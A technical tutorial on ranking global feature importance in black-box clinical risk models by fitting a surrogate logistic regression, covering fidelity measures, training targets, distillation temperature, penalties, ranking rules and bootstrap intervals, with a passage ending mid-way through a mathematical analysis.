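# Global feature importance for black-box clinical models from a surrogate logistic regression

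## Black-box clinical models and the idea of explaining them with a simpler one

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes information about a patient and returns the probability of an event, such as death in hospital, readmission within 30 days or a heart attack in the next ten years. Some are simple enough to fit on a printed card. Others are black boxes, whose inputs and outputs a doctor can see but whose workings can't be inspected directly. One way to find out what a black box relies on is to fit a simpler model to its predictions and examine that model instead. If the simpler model is a logistic regression, its coefficients give a score for each input. Sorting these scores by size gives a ranking of global feature importance, meaning how much the model relies on each input across a whole population of patients.

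In *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) distinguish risk prediction from diagnosis. A diagnostic model helps detect a disease that is usually already present, while a risk model estimates what will happen to a patient later. Health records and free text were the most common inputs in the 89 publications they reviewed, whereas images are more common in diagnosis.

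### Why some models are opaque

When a clinical model is a black box, the usual reason is its size. *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction* explains that a deep neural network passes its inputs through many stacked nonlinear layers, which typically hold millions of weights. Anyone who has the model file can print every weight, but in general no single weight represents age or blood pressure, so reading the weights doesn't help answer clinical questions.

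The form of the input can add to the difficulty, because many models read sequences of records, scans or clinical notes, while a simple regression takes a table with one row per patient. Huang, Lu and Ma (2026), in *Visualizing and Interpreting Temporal Care Team Dynamics for Cancer Survival Risk Analysis*, trained networks on weekly snapshots of which staff had read or written which notes about each of 505 cancer patients. The input is a growing graph of people and documents. Before ranking features, an analyst must reduce this graph to named quantities, such as how often nurses have opened the patient's notes.

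Some clinical models are black boxes because their workings are secret. Hospitals already use the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial warning score for low blood pressure during surgery, but the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* lists it as opaque and undisclosed. A hospital can do little with such a model beyond feeding in patient data and collecting the predictions. Fitting a surrogate requires only these data and predictions, which is much of the method's appeal.

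### Logistic regression, log-odds and odds ratios

Logistic regression works with odds. If a patient's probability of dying is p, the odds are p/(1−p), so a 10% risk means odds of 0.1/0.9, or one death for every nine survivors. The logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, can take any value from minus infinity to plus infinity. A model can therefore add up as many terms as it likes on that scale and still end with a probability between 0 and 1:

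$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

The x's are the patient's inputs and the β's are the coefficients. Fitting the model ordinarily means finding the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

If input x₁ rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same, the log-odds rise by β₁ and the odds multiply by e^β₁, which is called the odds ratio. For example, if diabetes (coded 1 if present, 0 if not) has a coefficient of 0.7, it roughly doubles the odds, since e^0.7 is about 2. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, the odds go from 0.11 to 0.22, and the risk rises to 0.22/1.22, or about 18%. Doubling the odds nearly doubles the risk only when the risk is small, so the same coefficient moves a 1% risk to about 2% but a 50% risk to about 67%.

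The size of a coefficient also depends on the unit. A coefficient of 0.05 per year of age equals 0.5 per decade, so age's position in a ranking by raw coefficients would depend on the unit the analyst chose. *Explainable Machine Learning for Sepsis Outcome Prediction* (2026) puts all inputs on a common scale before fitting and then ranks them by the absolute size of these standardised coefficients. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), a working group of experts saw a ranking by odds ratio for a model of heart-attack risk. Sorting odds ratios from high to low can be misleading, because an odds ratio of 0.5 would land near the bottom even though it is as strong an effect as one of 2, in the opposite direction.

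Both of those regressions were the prediction model, trained on what happened to patients. The arithmetic is the same in a surrogate, but the coefficients describe the black box's predictions. A coefficient of 0.7 for diabetes means that the black box's predicted odds of death, as far as the surrogate can reproduce them, are about twice as high for patients with diabetes. It does not show whether those patients actually die more often.

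### Surrogates, global and local explanation, and fidelity

A surrogate is a simpler model that an analyst trains to reproduce the black box's outputs, without using the patients' outcomes. According to the ICO's *Annexe 3*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, the surrogate is often a decision tree or a list of rules. A logistic regression can also be used. Each of these is a self-interpretable explainer, a surrogate whose own parameters are the explanation, so no further method is needed to interpret it.

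A global explanation describes how the inputs contribute to a model's predictions across a whole population, while a local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why a patient with particular values received a 40% risk. The two can differ because a global ranking describes average behaviour, so an input that strongly affects the predictions for a few patients may still rank low. Surrogates can be local or global. LIME fits a small linear model to the black box's responses around a single patient, whereas a global surrogate uses one set of coefficients for all patients.

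Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the black box on a stated set of patients. A surrogate may match the black box well on a general ward and badly in intensive care. Fidelity is separate from accuracy, so a surrogate can match an inaccurate black box almost perfectly and still explain it well.

Papers in this literature repeatedly use two measures, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and R². AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. When used to measure fidelity, R² is the share of the variation in the black box's predictions that the surrogate's predictions account for, and a value of 1 means the two sets of predictions are identical. AUC calculated against recorded outcomes measures accuracy,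 so a high AUC for the surrogate does not show that it resembles the black box.

### What a ranking is supposed to answer

Suppose one input to a hospital's mortality model is whether the patient has seen the palliative-care team. A reader of a feature-importance ranking might want to know whether the model uses that input, whether the input predicts death, or whether it causes death, and the answers can differ. Palliative consultations predict death because doctors request them for patients who are already dying, so the association is not evidence that consultations cause death. And the model may not use the input at all if diagnoses and drug orders carry the same information.

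These questions also require different evidence. To learn what the model uses, an analyst studies how its outputs vary with its inputs, without needing to know which patients died. Finding out what predicts death requires recorded deaths, and the natural tool is an outcome regression, which is a logistic regression with the same inputs, trained on the patients' recorded outcomes. Identifying causes requires a randomised trial, or observational data together with assumptions about how treated and untreated patients otherwise differ.

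A surrogate helps show what the black-box model uses. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), an article in *Minds and Machines*, contrasts surrogates, which target another model, with the simplified models of the natural and social sciences, which target some phenomenon in the world. The surrogate's coefficients are only indirect evidence of what the black box uses, because they apply to it only as far as the two models agree.

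Published work often treats explanations of a model's predictions as findings about patients. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* (Caterson, Lewin and Williamson, 2024) reviewed 76 studies that applied explanation methods to tabular health records, and found that most of them emphasised causal reasoning, especially in work on COVID-19. One of the 76 fitted a decision tree to a random forest's predictions of dementia, and reported from the tree that a person who fails to identify all three animals in a cognitive test has a 95% chance of developing the disease. Because the tree was fitted to the forest's predictions, this figure is accurate for patients only if the forest's probabilities match how often such people develop dementia.

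The narrative review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* warns that, in cardiac surgery, explanations of this kind approximate the model and do not describe a causal mechanism. Many studies do not state which question their explanations are meant to answer. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections*, examined 98 models and found little information about what the explanations were for.

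Different measures of feature importance can rank the same inputs differently. La Cava, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretation of machine learning predictions for patient outcomes in electronic health records*, compared statistical tests on single inputs, information-theoretic measures, permutation importance and normalised logistic coefficients. The scores correlated poorly, even where the models performed about equally well. Some disagreement is expected, because a test on one input shows whether that input predicts the outcome by itself, while permutation importance measures how much accuracy a particular model loses when the input's values are shuffled among patients.

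### From extracted trees to present clinical use

The idea dates back to at least 1995, when Craven and Shavlik described an algorithm called TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN generates cases by drawing each input's values from their distribution in the training data, runs them through a neural network, and grows a decision tree to reproduce the network's classifications. It needs no access to the network's internal workings.

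One of their tests used records of 303 patients from a heart-disease dataset. The network classified 84.5% of unseen patients correctly, compared with 71.0% for a conventional tree trained on the recorded diagnoses. The tree extracted from the network reached 81.8% and agreed with the network on 94.1% of patients. It was probably more accurate than the conventional tree because TREPAN can query the network for as many cases as it needs, whereas an ordinary tree soon runs short of patients as it branches. Across the paper's four datasets, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. Craven and Shavlik reported both accuracy and fidelity, but much of the later clinical work did not.

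A second line of work aimed instead for small models that take less computation to run, and did not need them to be interpretable. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators on compressing many models into one. In distillation, a small student model learns from the probabilities that a large teacher model assigns, called soft labels or soft targets. These carry more information than a yes or no. For example, two patients who both survived have the same recorded outcome, but if the teacher gave one a 45% risk of death and the other 5%, the student can learn from that difference. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also learned from the teacher's soft targets. The teacher made 67.

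Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015) used distillation to explain deep networks in *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*. They studied 398 patients with respiratory failure in intensive care at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, of whom 80 died within 60 days. Logistic regression trained on the outcomes had an AUC of 0.69 for predicting death, and the best deep network, which read the daily measurements as a sequence, had 0.77. Boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, scored 0.72 when trained on the outcomes and 0.77 when trained on that network's predictions. These differences are modest relative to the standard deviation of about 0.06 in each figure.

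The student in that study was also hard to read. It could contain up to 100 trees, so the researchers had to summarise it with its own importance scores. Single trees trained on the same kind of soft labels were easier to follow, but none exceeded an AUC of 0.71. The comparison used AUC against real outcomes, so it showed that the students predicted well, but not that they made the same predictions as their teachers for the same patients.

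Both lines of work continue. *Interpretable Heart Disease Prediction via a Weighted Ensemble Model* (2025) still uses surrogate decision trees alongside newer methods. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, extended the approach to large language models, fitting linear regressions to the models' risk estimates for thousands of simulated patients.

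The word "surrogate" has come to be used more loosely. The cancer system of Huang and colleagues includes what they call a logistic regression surrogate, but they train it on recorded survival, with counts of staff activity as inputs, so it is an outcome regression. They warn that its coefficients neither directly decompose the network nor show causal effects. Yet when a user imagines, say, 20% less surgical involvement, their what-if panel uses those coefficients to shift the network's own risk estimate without rerunning the network. They offer the panel for exploration only, and this caution is warranted because the panel uses a coefficient learned from survival outcomes in place of the network's sensitivity to that input.

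### How common surrogates are beside SHAP

Few clinical studies use global surrogates. Caterson and colleagues reviewed 76 studies published between 2017 and 2023 and found that six used one. Sixty-three used SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory. The reviewers attribute SHAP's popularity partly to its ability to provide a global ranking of inputs, a picture of how each input relates to the prediction, and an explanation for each patient. They add that authors seldom justify the choice.

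Later reviews show the same order of preference. Among the surgical-infection models that Sun and colleagues examined, 62 were black boxes, and 47 of those came with a stated explanation method. SHAP was used for 27, permutation importance for seven and regression coefficients for three. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found 56 studies that reported an explanation method. Of these, 26 used SHAP and ten used coefficients, but only three explained a deep model. The coefficients in such counts often come from regressions that were themselves the prediction model, so the figures overstate the use of surrogates. In some fields, any explanation is rare. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found an explicit method in 16 of 169 studies.

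The more serious finding in the review by Caterson and colleagues is that studies using a global surrogate rarely reported its fidelity, or how well it matched the black box. Of the 76 studies reviewed, 70 reported an AUC for the prediction model, but only one of the six that used a global surrogate reported its fidelity. The match was poor, with an R² of 0.68 for one model and 0.57 for another, which leaves about a third of the variation in the first model's predictions and over two fifths in the second's unaccounted for. Readers of the other five studies had no figure for judging whether the surrogate described the black box at all.

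## How a surrogate logistic regression is fitted and turned into a ranking

Fitting a surrogate takes little computing, but the analyst's choices can change the ranking even when the black box stays the same. Moreira, Sindhgatta and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Interpretability Techniques for Deep Learning in Predictive Process Analytics*, describe the basic procedure as collecting the black box's predictions for a dataset, training a simple model on the same data to reproduce them, and measuring how well it does so.

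In the formulas below, pᵢ is the black box's predicted probability for patient i, and vᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)) is the same prediction as log-odds. The surrogate's log-odds are zᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ₁ + … + βₖxᵢₖ, and its probability is qᵢ = 1/(1+e^(−zᵢ)).

### Choosing the fitting population

The analyst fits the surrogate on the inputs of a set of patients called the fitting population. Neither the fit nor the fidelity check uses these patients' outcomes. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) studied models trained on a large stroke trial. They could measure fidelity on all 7,686 test patients, including the 108 whose six-month outcome was unknown.

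The surrogate can be fitted on the patients used to train the black box, and Hinton and colleagues found that reusing the training set works well for distillation. But a flexible model may have partly memorised those patients, and its predictions for them can be more extreme than for new patients with similar inputs. Held-out patients avoid this problem. Liu and Yang fitted a surrogate on the training patients but measured its fidelity on patients who joined the trial later, which would expose agreement with the black box that held only for the earlier group.

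An outside auditor often has no access to the training data. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, analyse the case where one can query a model but has only fresh inputs, possibly from a different population. They aim to improve prediction, and they note that a student fitted this way sometimes predicts outcomes better than its teacher and sometimes substantially worse. When the student is meant to explain the teacher, a difference in either direction is a loss of fidelity.

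A simulator can produce any number of patients, but many of them may be impossible. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) simulated people by adding random noise to five numerical columns of a census dataset. About 73% of the simulated people broke a physical constraint, mostly by having negative capital gains or losses. Preserving the correlations between columns did not help, but resampling real records from the same neighbourhood produced no violations. Preserving correlations did help to avoid combinations that are possible but rare. The mean radius and perimeter of cell nuclei in samples from breast masses, for example, are almost perfectly correlated. When they were simulated independently, 66% of pairs were unusual compared with real data, against 12% when the simulation kept the correlation. A black box has had little or no training on impossible or rare cases,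 but its outputs for them still affect the regression's coefficients. The simulator also fixes how common each condition is, which affects any ranking that depends on prevalence. Han and colleagues, for example, gave every category an equal share of their simulated patients.

Even when the surrogate is fitted to real patients, its coefficients depend on the mix of patients. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the largest subgroup dominates a single global fit, and how a trend in the whole population can reverse within its subgroups. If nine in ten fitting patients come from general wards, the coefficients mostly describe how the black box treats ward patients. An analyst who wants to know what the black box relies on in intensive care should fit the surrogate to intensive care patients.

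### Building inputs that a person can read

Patients' hospital records differ in length. Moreira and colleagues used logs of about 150,000 medical activities for 1,142 cancer patients, in which one patient might have 70 activities and another 300. A regression needs a row of numbers of fixed length, so an analyst can summarise each record by counting the blood tests, taking the last creatinine value, or computing how fast creatinine rose over two days. Huang and colleagues used running totals of staff and note activity, with one row per patient per week.

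Notes can be converted into word counts. In *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on 72,680 German applications for long-term care benefits. Its inputs were phrases of one to three words, with more weight for rarer phrases. They excluded phrases that occurred in only one document or in more than 30% of documents. The classifier was not a surrogate, because they trained it on the assessors' decisions, but a surrogate could use the same inputs. For images, the inputs can be findings that a specialist or a detection program extracts, such as the number of haemorrhages in a retinal photograph.

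A summary limits what the surrogate can reveal. If the black box responds to falling blood pressure and the table holds only the last reading, the coefficient for that reading absorbs part of the fall's effect, and the rest lowers the surrogate's fidelity. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, propose a test for missing inputs that also requires recorded outcomes. They fit one model to the black box's scores and another to the outcomes, using the same inputs. If the black box used a missing input that helps to predict the outcome, the two models should tend to make large errors on the same people. By this test, a public dataset on COMPAS, a proprietary reoffending-risk score, probably lacks inputs that the score uses.

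An analyst with too many columns may want to shorten the list before fitting. *Interpreting Black-box Machine Learning Models for high-dimensional Datasets* (2022) probes and perturbs the black box to find its most important inputs and trains the surrogate on those alone. In *Subclinical Atrial Fibrillation Prediction in Patients with CIED*, Lan, Lin and colleagues (2025) started with a network that predicts a silent heart-rhythm disorder in pacemaker patients and distilled it into a logistic regression. Of the 27 inputs, they kept the ten with the highest SHAP scores. The surrogate's coefficients can reorder those ten, but the 17 inputs with lower SHAP scores can't appear in the ranking.

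### The training target

The surrogate can learn from the black box's yes/no decision, its probability or its log-odds. For the decision, the analyst picks a cut-off c and sets hᵢ to 1 if pᵢ ≥ c and to 0 otherwise. The loss is the usual one for logistic regression, with the black box's decision in place of the patient's outcome:

$$L_{\text{decision}} = -\sum_i \left[h_i \log q_i + (1-h_i)\log(1-q_i)\right]$$

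With a cut-off of 50%, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1, as Burger points out. Yes/no labels also work badly as a target when the black box is close to linear, which is when a surrogate ought to work best. A weighted sum of the inputs may then separate every yes from every no, and the loss keeps falling as the coefficients grow, so the regression has no finite solution. A penalty on large coefficients stops the growth, but their size then depends on the penalty. If the outcome is rare, nearly every label may be a no at this cut-off.

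To use soft labels, the analyst replaces the decision with the probability:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i \left[p_i \log q_i + (1-p_i)\log(1-q_i)\right]$$

If the software accepts only 0 or 1 as a target, the analyst can enter each patient twice, once as a death with weight pᵢ and once as a survivor with weight 1−pᵢ, which gives the same loss. Without a penalty, the surrogate's average predicted risk over the fitting population equals the black box's.

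Burger fitted logistic surrogates to the black box's decisions and to soft labels, and found almost no difference in fidelity. The mean squared difference from the black box's probabilities was 0.0536 for decisions and 0.0537 for soft labels. The experiment had two inputs and centred on points where the black box gave a probability near 50%, so both decisions were common. It is therefore weak evidence about a mortality model whose predictions seldom reach 50%.

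The remaining option is to fit the log-odds by least squares:

$$L_{\text{log-odds}} = \sum_i (v_i - z_i)^2$$

Liu and Yang fitted their analyst's surrogate by least squares on the log-odds scale, which weights every patient's error equally, including those of the many low-risk patients. Predicting 1% where the black box gives 0.1% is therefore as bad as predicting 91% where it gives 50%. Under the soft-label loss, a small error in log-odds has a weight of about pᵢ(1−pᵢ), so a patient at 50% counts about 25 times as much as one at 1%. This makes soft labels better suited to a ranking meant to describe the patients at appreciable risk.

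Least squares on the log-odds fails if the black box returns a probability of exactly 0 or 1, as a random forest does when all its trees agree, because the log-odds are then infinite. The analyst has to limit how close the probabilities can get to 0 and 1. A floor of 0.001 gives log-odds of −6.9 and a floor of 0.000001 gives −13.8, so the choice of limit can change the coefficients even if it affects only a handful of patients.

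Some black boxes return a score that isn't a probability. Tan and colleagues fitted their surrogates, a more flexible kind of additive model, to such scores by squared error. If a score was not linearly related to outcomes, they first transformed it to the log-odds scale. They also checked the approach on a published formula for finding weapons in police stops, which gives 3 points for a suspicious object and 1 point each for two other circumstances. From 126,457 scored records with 40 features, the surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of zero. This is the easiest case, because the scoring formula was a weighted sum.

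### Distillation temperature

Distillation uses a number T, called the temperature, to soften the teacher's predictions before the student learns from them. Hinton and colleagues divide the log-odds of both teacher and student by T, convert them to probabilities, and apply the soft-label loss. At T = 4, a risk of 1% becomes 24% and a risk of 0.1% becomes 15%, so a difference that was very small on the probability scale now affects the fit.

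For a yes/no outcome, a temperature of T = 1 gives the ordinary soft-label loss. Hinton and colleagues show that distillation at very high temperatures is equivalent to least squares on the log-odds, so intermediate temperatures are a compromise between the two losses. In their tests on handwritten digits, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results for a fairly large student, but a student with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. Intermediate values are worth trying for a logistic regression because it is an even smaller student, but the digit tests measured accuracy and give no evidence about whether the coefficients rank inputs correctly.

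The analyst must correct for the temperature after training. If an unpenalised logistic regression is fitted directly to probabilities softened at T = 4, every coefficient is a quarter of its proper size. This does not change the order of the inputs, but it makes the odds ratios wrong.

Student models built for prediction are usually trained on the real outcomes as well as the teacher's predictions. *Knowledge distillation across teacher architectures for compact diabetic retinopathy grading* (2026) puts a weight of 0.3 on the true grades of eye disease and 0.7 on the teacher's softened predictions, and multiplies the second term by T² because raising the temperature T shrinks its gradients. *OC-Distill* (2026), which predicts risk in intensive care, also combines the two kinds of loss. Hinton and colleagues found the combination helpful because a small student cannot match its teacher exactly,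 and erring towards the correct answer improves its predictions. But a surrogate meant as an explanation should give the real outcomes zero weight, because they would move its coefficients towards those of an outcome regression.

### L1 and L2 penalties

A penalty adds a cost for large coefficients to whichever loss the analyst has chosen:

$$L + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2 \;\;\text{(L2, or ridge)} \qquad\qquad L + \lambda \sum_j \lvert\beta_j\rvert \;\;\text{(L1, or lasso)}$$

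λ sets the strength of the penalty, which normally excludes the intercept β₀. Both versions of the penalty depend on the inputs' units, so the inputs need a common scale before fitting.

In an example with two uncorrelated, standardised inputs, the unpenalised coefficients are 0.60 and 0.20, L is the mean squared error on the log-odds, and λ = 0.5. The L2 penalty divides both coefficients by 1.5, giving 0.40 and 0.13. The L1 penalty subtracts 0.25 from each and stops at zero, giving 0.35 and 0. The second input then drops out of the ranking, although the black box uses it as much as before. When inputs are correlated, L2 tends to share the weight among them, while L1 may keep one and drop the others.

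In a regression fitted to patient outcomes, penalties mainly guard against fitting chance variation in who lived and who died. Most black boxes return the same output for the same input, so a surrogate usually has no such noise to fit. A penalty can still keep coefficients finite, stabilise them when inputs are correlated, or reduce the number of features in the ranking. The analyst should choose the penalty strength λ by fidelity to the black box on held-out patients, because tuning it for accuracy against outcomes would again favour predicting outcomes over describing the black box.

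### Measuring fidelity

The analyst compares the two models on m patients whose data were not used in the fit. A bar marks an average over those patients, and dᵢ is the difference between patient i's ranks by predicted risk under the two models.

| Measure | Formula | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| R² on probabilities | $1-\frac{\sum_i (q_i-p_i)^2}{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}$ | large relative errors at low risk |
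| R² on log-odds | $1-\frac{\sum_i (z_i-v_i)^2}{\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^2}$ | errors at high risk, if most patients are at low risk |
| Mean absolute error | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \lvert q_i-p_i\rvert$ | a useless surrogate, if all risks are small |
| Agreement of decisions | share of patients for whom $q_i$ and $p_i$ fall on the same side of the cut-off | a useless surrogate, if one decision is rare |
| Spearman rank correlation | $1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$, without ties | risks that are all too high or too low |

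R² compares the surrogate with a constant prediction, so an R² of 0 means the surrogate does no better than predicting the average for everyone. *When stakes are high* (2020), a paper from outside medicine, calculates R² against the black box's predictions and also reports correlations. Its generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, captured 90% of the variance on average over six datasets, more than either decision trees or plain linear models. Some papers report a loss instead, such as *ExplainReduce* (2025), where "fidelity" is the average difference between surrogate and black box, so lower is better.

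The mean absolute error can also be calculated on log-odds. In Liu and Yang's study, the analyst's surrogate had a mean R² of 0.959 on log-odds across 32 models, with a mean absolute difference of 0.186, which puts the odds off by a factor of about 1.2. For the neural networks alone, the R² was 0.925 and the factor was about 1.35. A surrogate can therefore have an R² above 0.9 and still make errors that would matter near a treatment threshold.

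There is no general threshold for when a surrogate is good enough, but it can sometimes be compared with an approximation already in use. *Petal-X* (2024) fits linear surrogates to SCORE2, a pair of formulas for the risk of heart disease and stroke, one for each sex. It measures fidelity by rank correlation and compares the result with the printed colour charts that doctors already use to approximate these formulas.

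Each of these figures is an average over the evaluation patients, and the fit can be much worse for a small group of them. Near the points that Burger's surrogates were meant to explain, the mean squared difference was 0.109, about twice the overall figure. Only 4% of the evaluation sample lay that close, so their larger differences barely affected the overall figure.

The list excludes AUC against patients' outcomes because two models can have the same AUC while making different predictions. Suppose Ann and Bob died, and Cat and Dan survived. One model orders them from highest to lowest risk as Ann, Cat, Bob, Dan, and another as Bob, Dan, Ann, Cat. Each model ranks the patient who died above the survivor in three of the four possible pairs, so both have an AUC of 0.75. But the rank correlation between them is −0.6, so one would be a very poor explanation of the other.

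Lan and colleagues reported both the logistic regression's performance and its agreement with their network. On one validation fold of about 25 patients, the network had an AUC of 0.891 and the logistic regression 0.882, which they describe as retaining 99.1% of the network's performance. The two models' probabilities had a correlation of 0.909 and differed by an average of 0.116, or nearly 12 percentage points, per patient. This direct comparison shows that the logistic regression copies the network fairly well, but less closely than the 99.1% figure would suggest.

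### From coefficients to a ranking

Suppose the surrogate has a coefficient of 0.05 per year of age and 1.2 for being on dialysis. In the fitting population, age has a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 12, and 3% of patients are on dialysis. A yes/no input with prevalence π has standard deviation √(π(1−π)), which here is √(0.03 × 0.97), or 0.17. The order of the two inputs depends on the rule:

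| Ranking rule | Age | Dialysis | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | 0.05 | 1.2 | dialysis |
| Standardised coefficient | 0.60 | 0.20 | age |
| Coefficient × average value, age counted from birth | 3.25 | 0.036 | age |
| Coefficient × average value, age counted from 65 | 0 | 0.036 | dialysis |

The raw coefficient for dialysis is the difference in the surrogate's log-odds between a patient on dialysis and an otherwise identical patient who is not, and it equals the effect of 24 years of age. The standardised coefficient measures how much the surrogate's log-odds vary across the population because of each input. Dialysis has a large effect on the log-odds of the 3% of patients who receive it and none on those of the other 97%. The standardised coefficient, printed with the prevalence, is the better default for global feature importance, but it changes with the population. If a simulator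 put half its patients on dialysis, the standard deviation of that input would be 0.5 and its standardised coefficient 0.60, the same as for age, even though the black box had not changed.

Lan and colleagues publish their surrogate with raw coefficients, −1.81 for male sex and 0.41 per millimetre of left atrial diameter (the width of one of the heart's upper chambers). Ranking by the size of these coefficients puts sex far ahead, but standardising them reverses the order. The diameters had a standard deviation of about 4.7 mm, judging by the figures for the two outcome groups. Just over half the patients were men, which gives sex a standard deviation of about 0.5. Multiplying each coefficient by its variable's standard deviation gives magnitudes of about 1.9 for diameter and 0.9 for sex.

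Multiplying a coefficient by the input's value gives that input's contribution to one patient's log-odds. Huang and colleagues use this rule to select the 80 largest contributions for each patient in each week. The rule makes sense for counts, where zero means absence, but less sense for age or blood pressure, as the last two rows of the table show. The ranking also depends on how the contributions are averaged. Şerbetci and colleagues found that multiplying each coefficient by the phrase's average value favoured common phrases. When they instead averaged contributions only over documents where the phrase had a positive contribution, rare phrases ranked highest. For dialysis, the average contribution is 0.036 over all patients and 1.2 over those on dialysis.

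Some inputs have several coefficients. Liu and Yang's surrogate had 42 terms for 25 clinical variables because it used curves for age, blood pressure and time since onset, plus two interactions. To get a single score for age, an analyst can add up the terms that involve only age and take the standard deviation of that sum across patients. For an input with one term, this method gives the absolute standardised coefficient, so its score is comparable with those of inputs that have several terms. An interaction belongs to two inputs, so it needs its own line in the ranking.

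### Bootstrap intervals for ranks

Without intervals, a ranking looks more certain than it is. To compute a bootstrap interval for each input's rank, the analyst randomly draws patients with replacement from the fitting population to make a new sample the same size as the original. The analyst then refits the surrogate, ranks the inputs again, and repeats the whole process perhaps 1,000 times. If dialysis ranks between 4th and 11th in the middle 95% of repeats, its 95% interval is 4 to 11.

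Burger's work shows why this is needed even when fidelity is stable. Drawing a second sample from the same pool of records changed the top-ranked input in 8% of 250 cases, while the average error stayed at 0.00642. Those surrogates were local, each fitted around a single record. A global fit on thousands of patients may be more stable, but inputs with similar scores can still swap ranks.

Each repeat must redo every step that depends on the data, including the scaling and any selection of inputs. In a sample of 2,000 patients, about 60 would be on dialysis, and resampling would typically move that number between 45 and 75. Even with a fixed coefficient, this moves the standardised score between 0.18 and 0.23. When a table has one row per patient per week, the analyst should draw whole patients, because weeks from the same patient are similar and drawing them separately would make the intervals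 too narrow.

These intervals measure only the uncertainty from the choice of patients used to fit the surrogate. They don't account for variation from retraining the black box, and they can be very narrow even when the surrogate has poor fidelity. With simulated data, an analyst can make the intervals as narrow as desired by simulating more patients.

The whole procedure, with standardised coefficients as the ranking rule, is as follows:

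```
INPUT   black box f, patient records R, number of repeats B

1  Choose fitting patients F and separate evaluation patients E.
2  For every patient i in F and E:
       x[i] = readable inputs built from R[i]
       p[i] = f(R[i]), kept within fixed limits such as 0.001 and 0.999
       v[i] = log(p[i] / (1 - p[i]))
3  Scale each input by its mean and standard deviation in F.
4  Choose a target: p with the soft-label loss, or v with least squares.
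   Choose the penalty by fidelity, using cross-validation within F.
5  Fit the intercept b0 and coefficients b on F. Use no outcomes.
6  On E, compute R2, mean absolute error and rank correlation
   between surrogate and black box, overall and by subgroup.
   If fidelity is too low for the purpose, revise the inputs or stop.
7  score[j] = |b[j]|. Sort the scores to get the ranking.
8  Repeat B times:
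       draw patients from F with replacement
       redo steps 3, 4, 5 and 7, and store each input's rank

OUTPUT  for each input: sign, score, rank and 95% interval of its rank
        for the surrogate: fidelity, target, penalty and a description of F
```

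## Mathematical analysis of what the coefficients mean

The coefficients of a correctly fitted surrogate can still mislead readers about the black box. They depend on how the black box works, but also on how common each input is in the fitting population, which inputs are correlated, and the penalty. They can even be identical to those of an outcome regression, which doesn't use the black box.

### When a surrogate equals the outcome regression

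As before, pᵢ is the black box's probability for patient i, qᵢ is the surrogate's, and zᵢ is the surrogate's log-odds. Let yᵢ be 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, and let xᵢ₀ equal 1 for everyone, so that the intercept has an input like the other coefficients. The soft-label loss can then be rewritten as

$$L_{\text{soft}} = \sum_i \left[\log(1+e^{z_i}) - p_i z_i\right]$$

An outcome regression minimises the same expression with yᵢ in place of pᵢ. At the minimum the derivative with respect to every coefficient is zero, which gives one equation per input j:

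$$\text{surrogate:}\;\; \sum_i x_{ij}(q_i - p_i) = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{outcome regression:}\;\; \sum_i x_{ij}(q_i - y_i) = 0$$

For a yes/no input such as diabetes, the surrogate's equation means that it predicts the same total number of deaths among patients with diabetes as the black box does. The outcome regression's equation means that its predicted deaths among those patients add up to the deaths that occurred. Subtracting one loss from the other gives

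$$L_{\text{soft}} - L_{\text{outcome}} = \sum_j \beta_j \sum_i x_{ij}(y_i - p_i)$$

If the inner sum is zero for every input, including the intercept, the two losses are equal for any coefficients. Both regressions then have the same solution, even if the analyst adds the same penalty to both. This holds for a black box of any shape, however non-linear.

In the following example, 400 patients fall into four groups of 100, and the regressions have two inputs, heart failure and kidney disease.

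| Group of 100 patients | Recorded deaths | Black box's predicted deaths | Either regression's predicted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 10 | 25 | 9.4 |
| Heart failure only | 20 | 5 | 20.6 |
| Kidney disease only | 20 | 5 | 20.6 |
| Both conditions | 40 | 55 | 39.4 |

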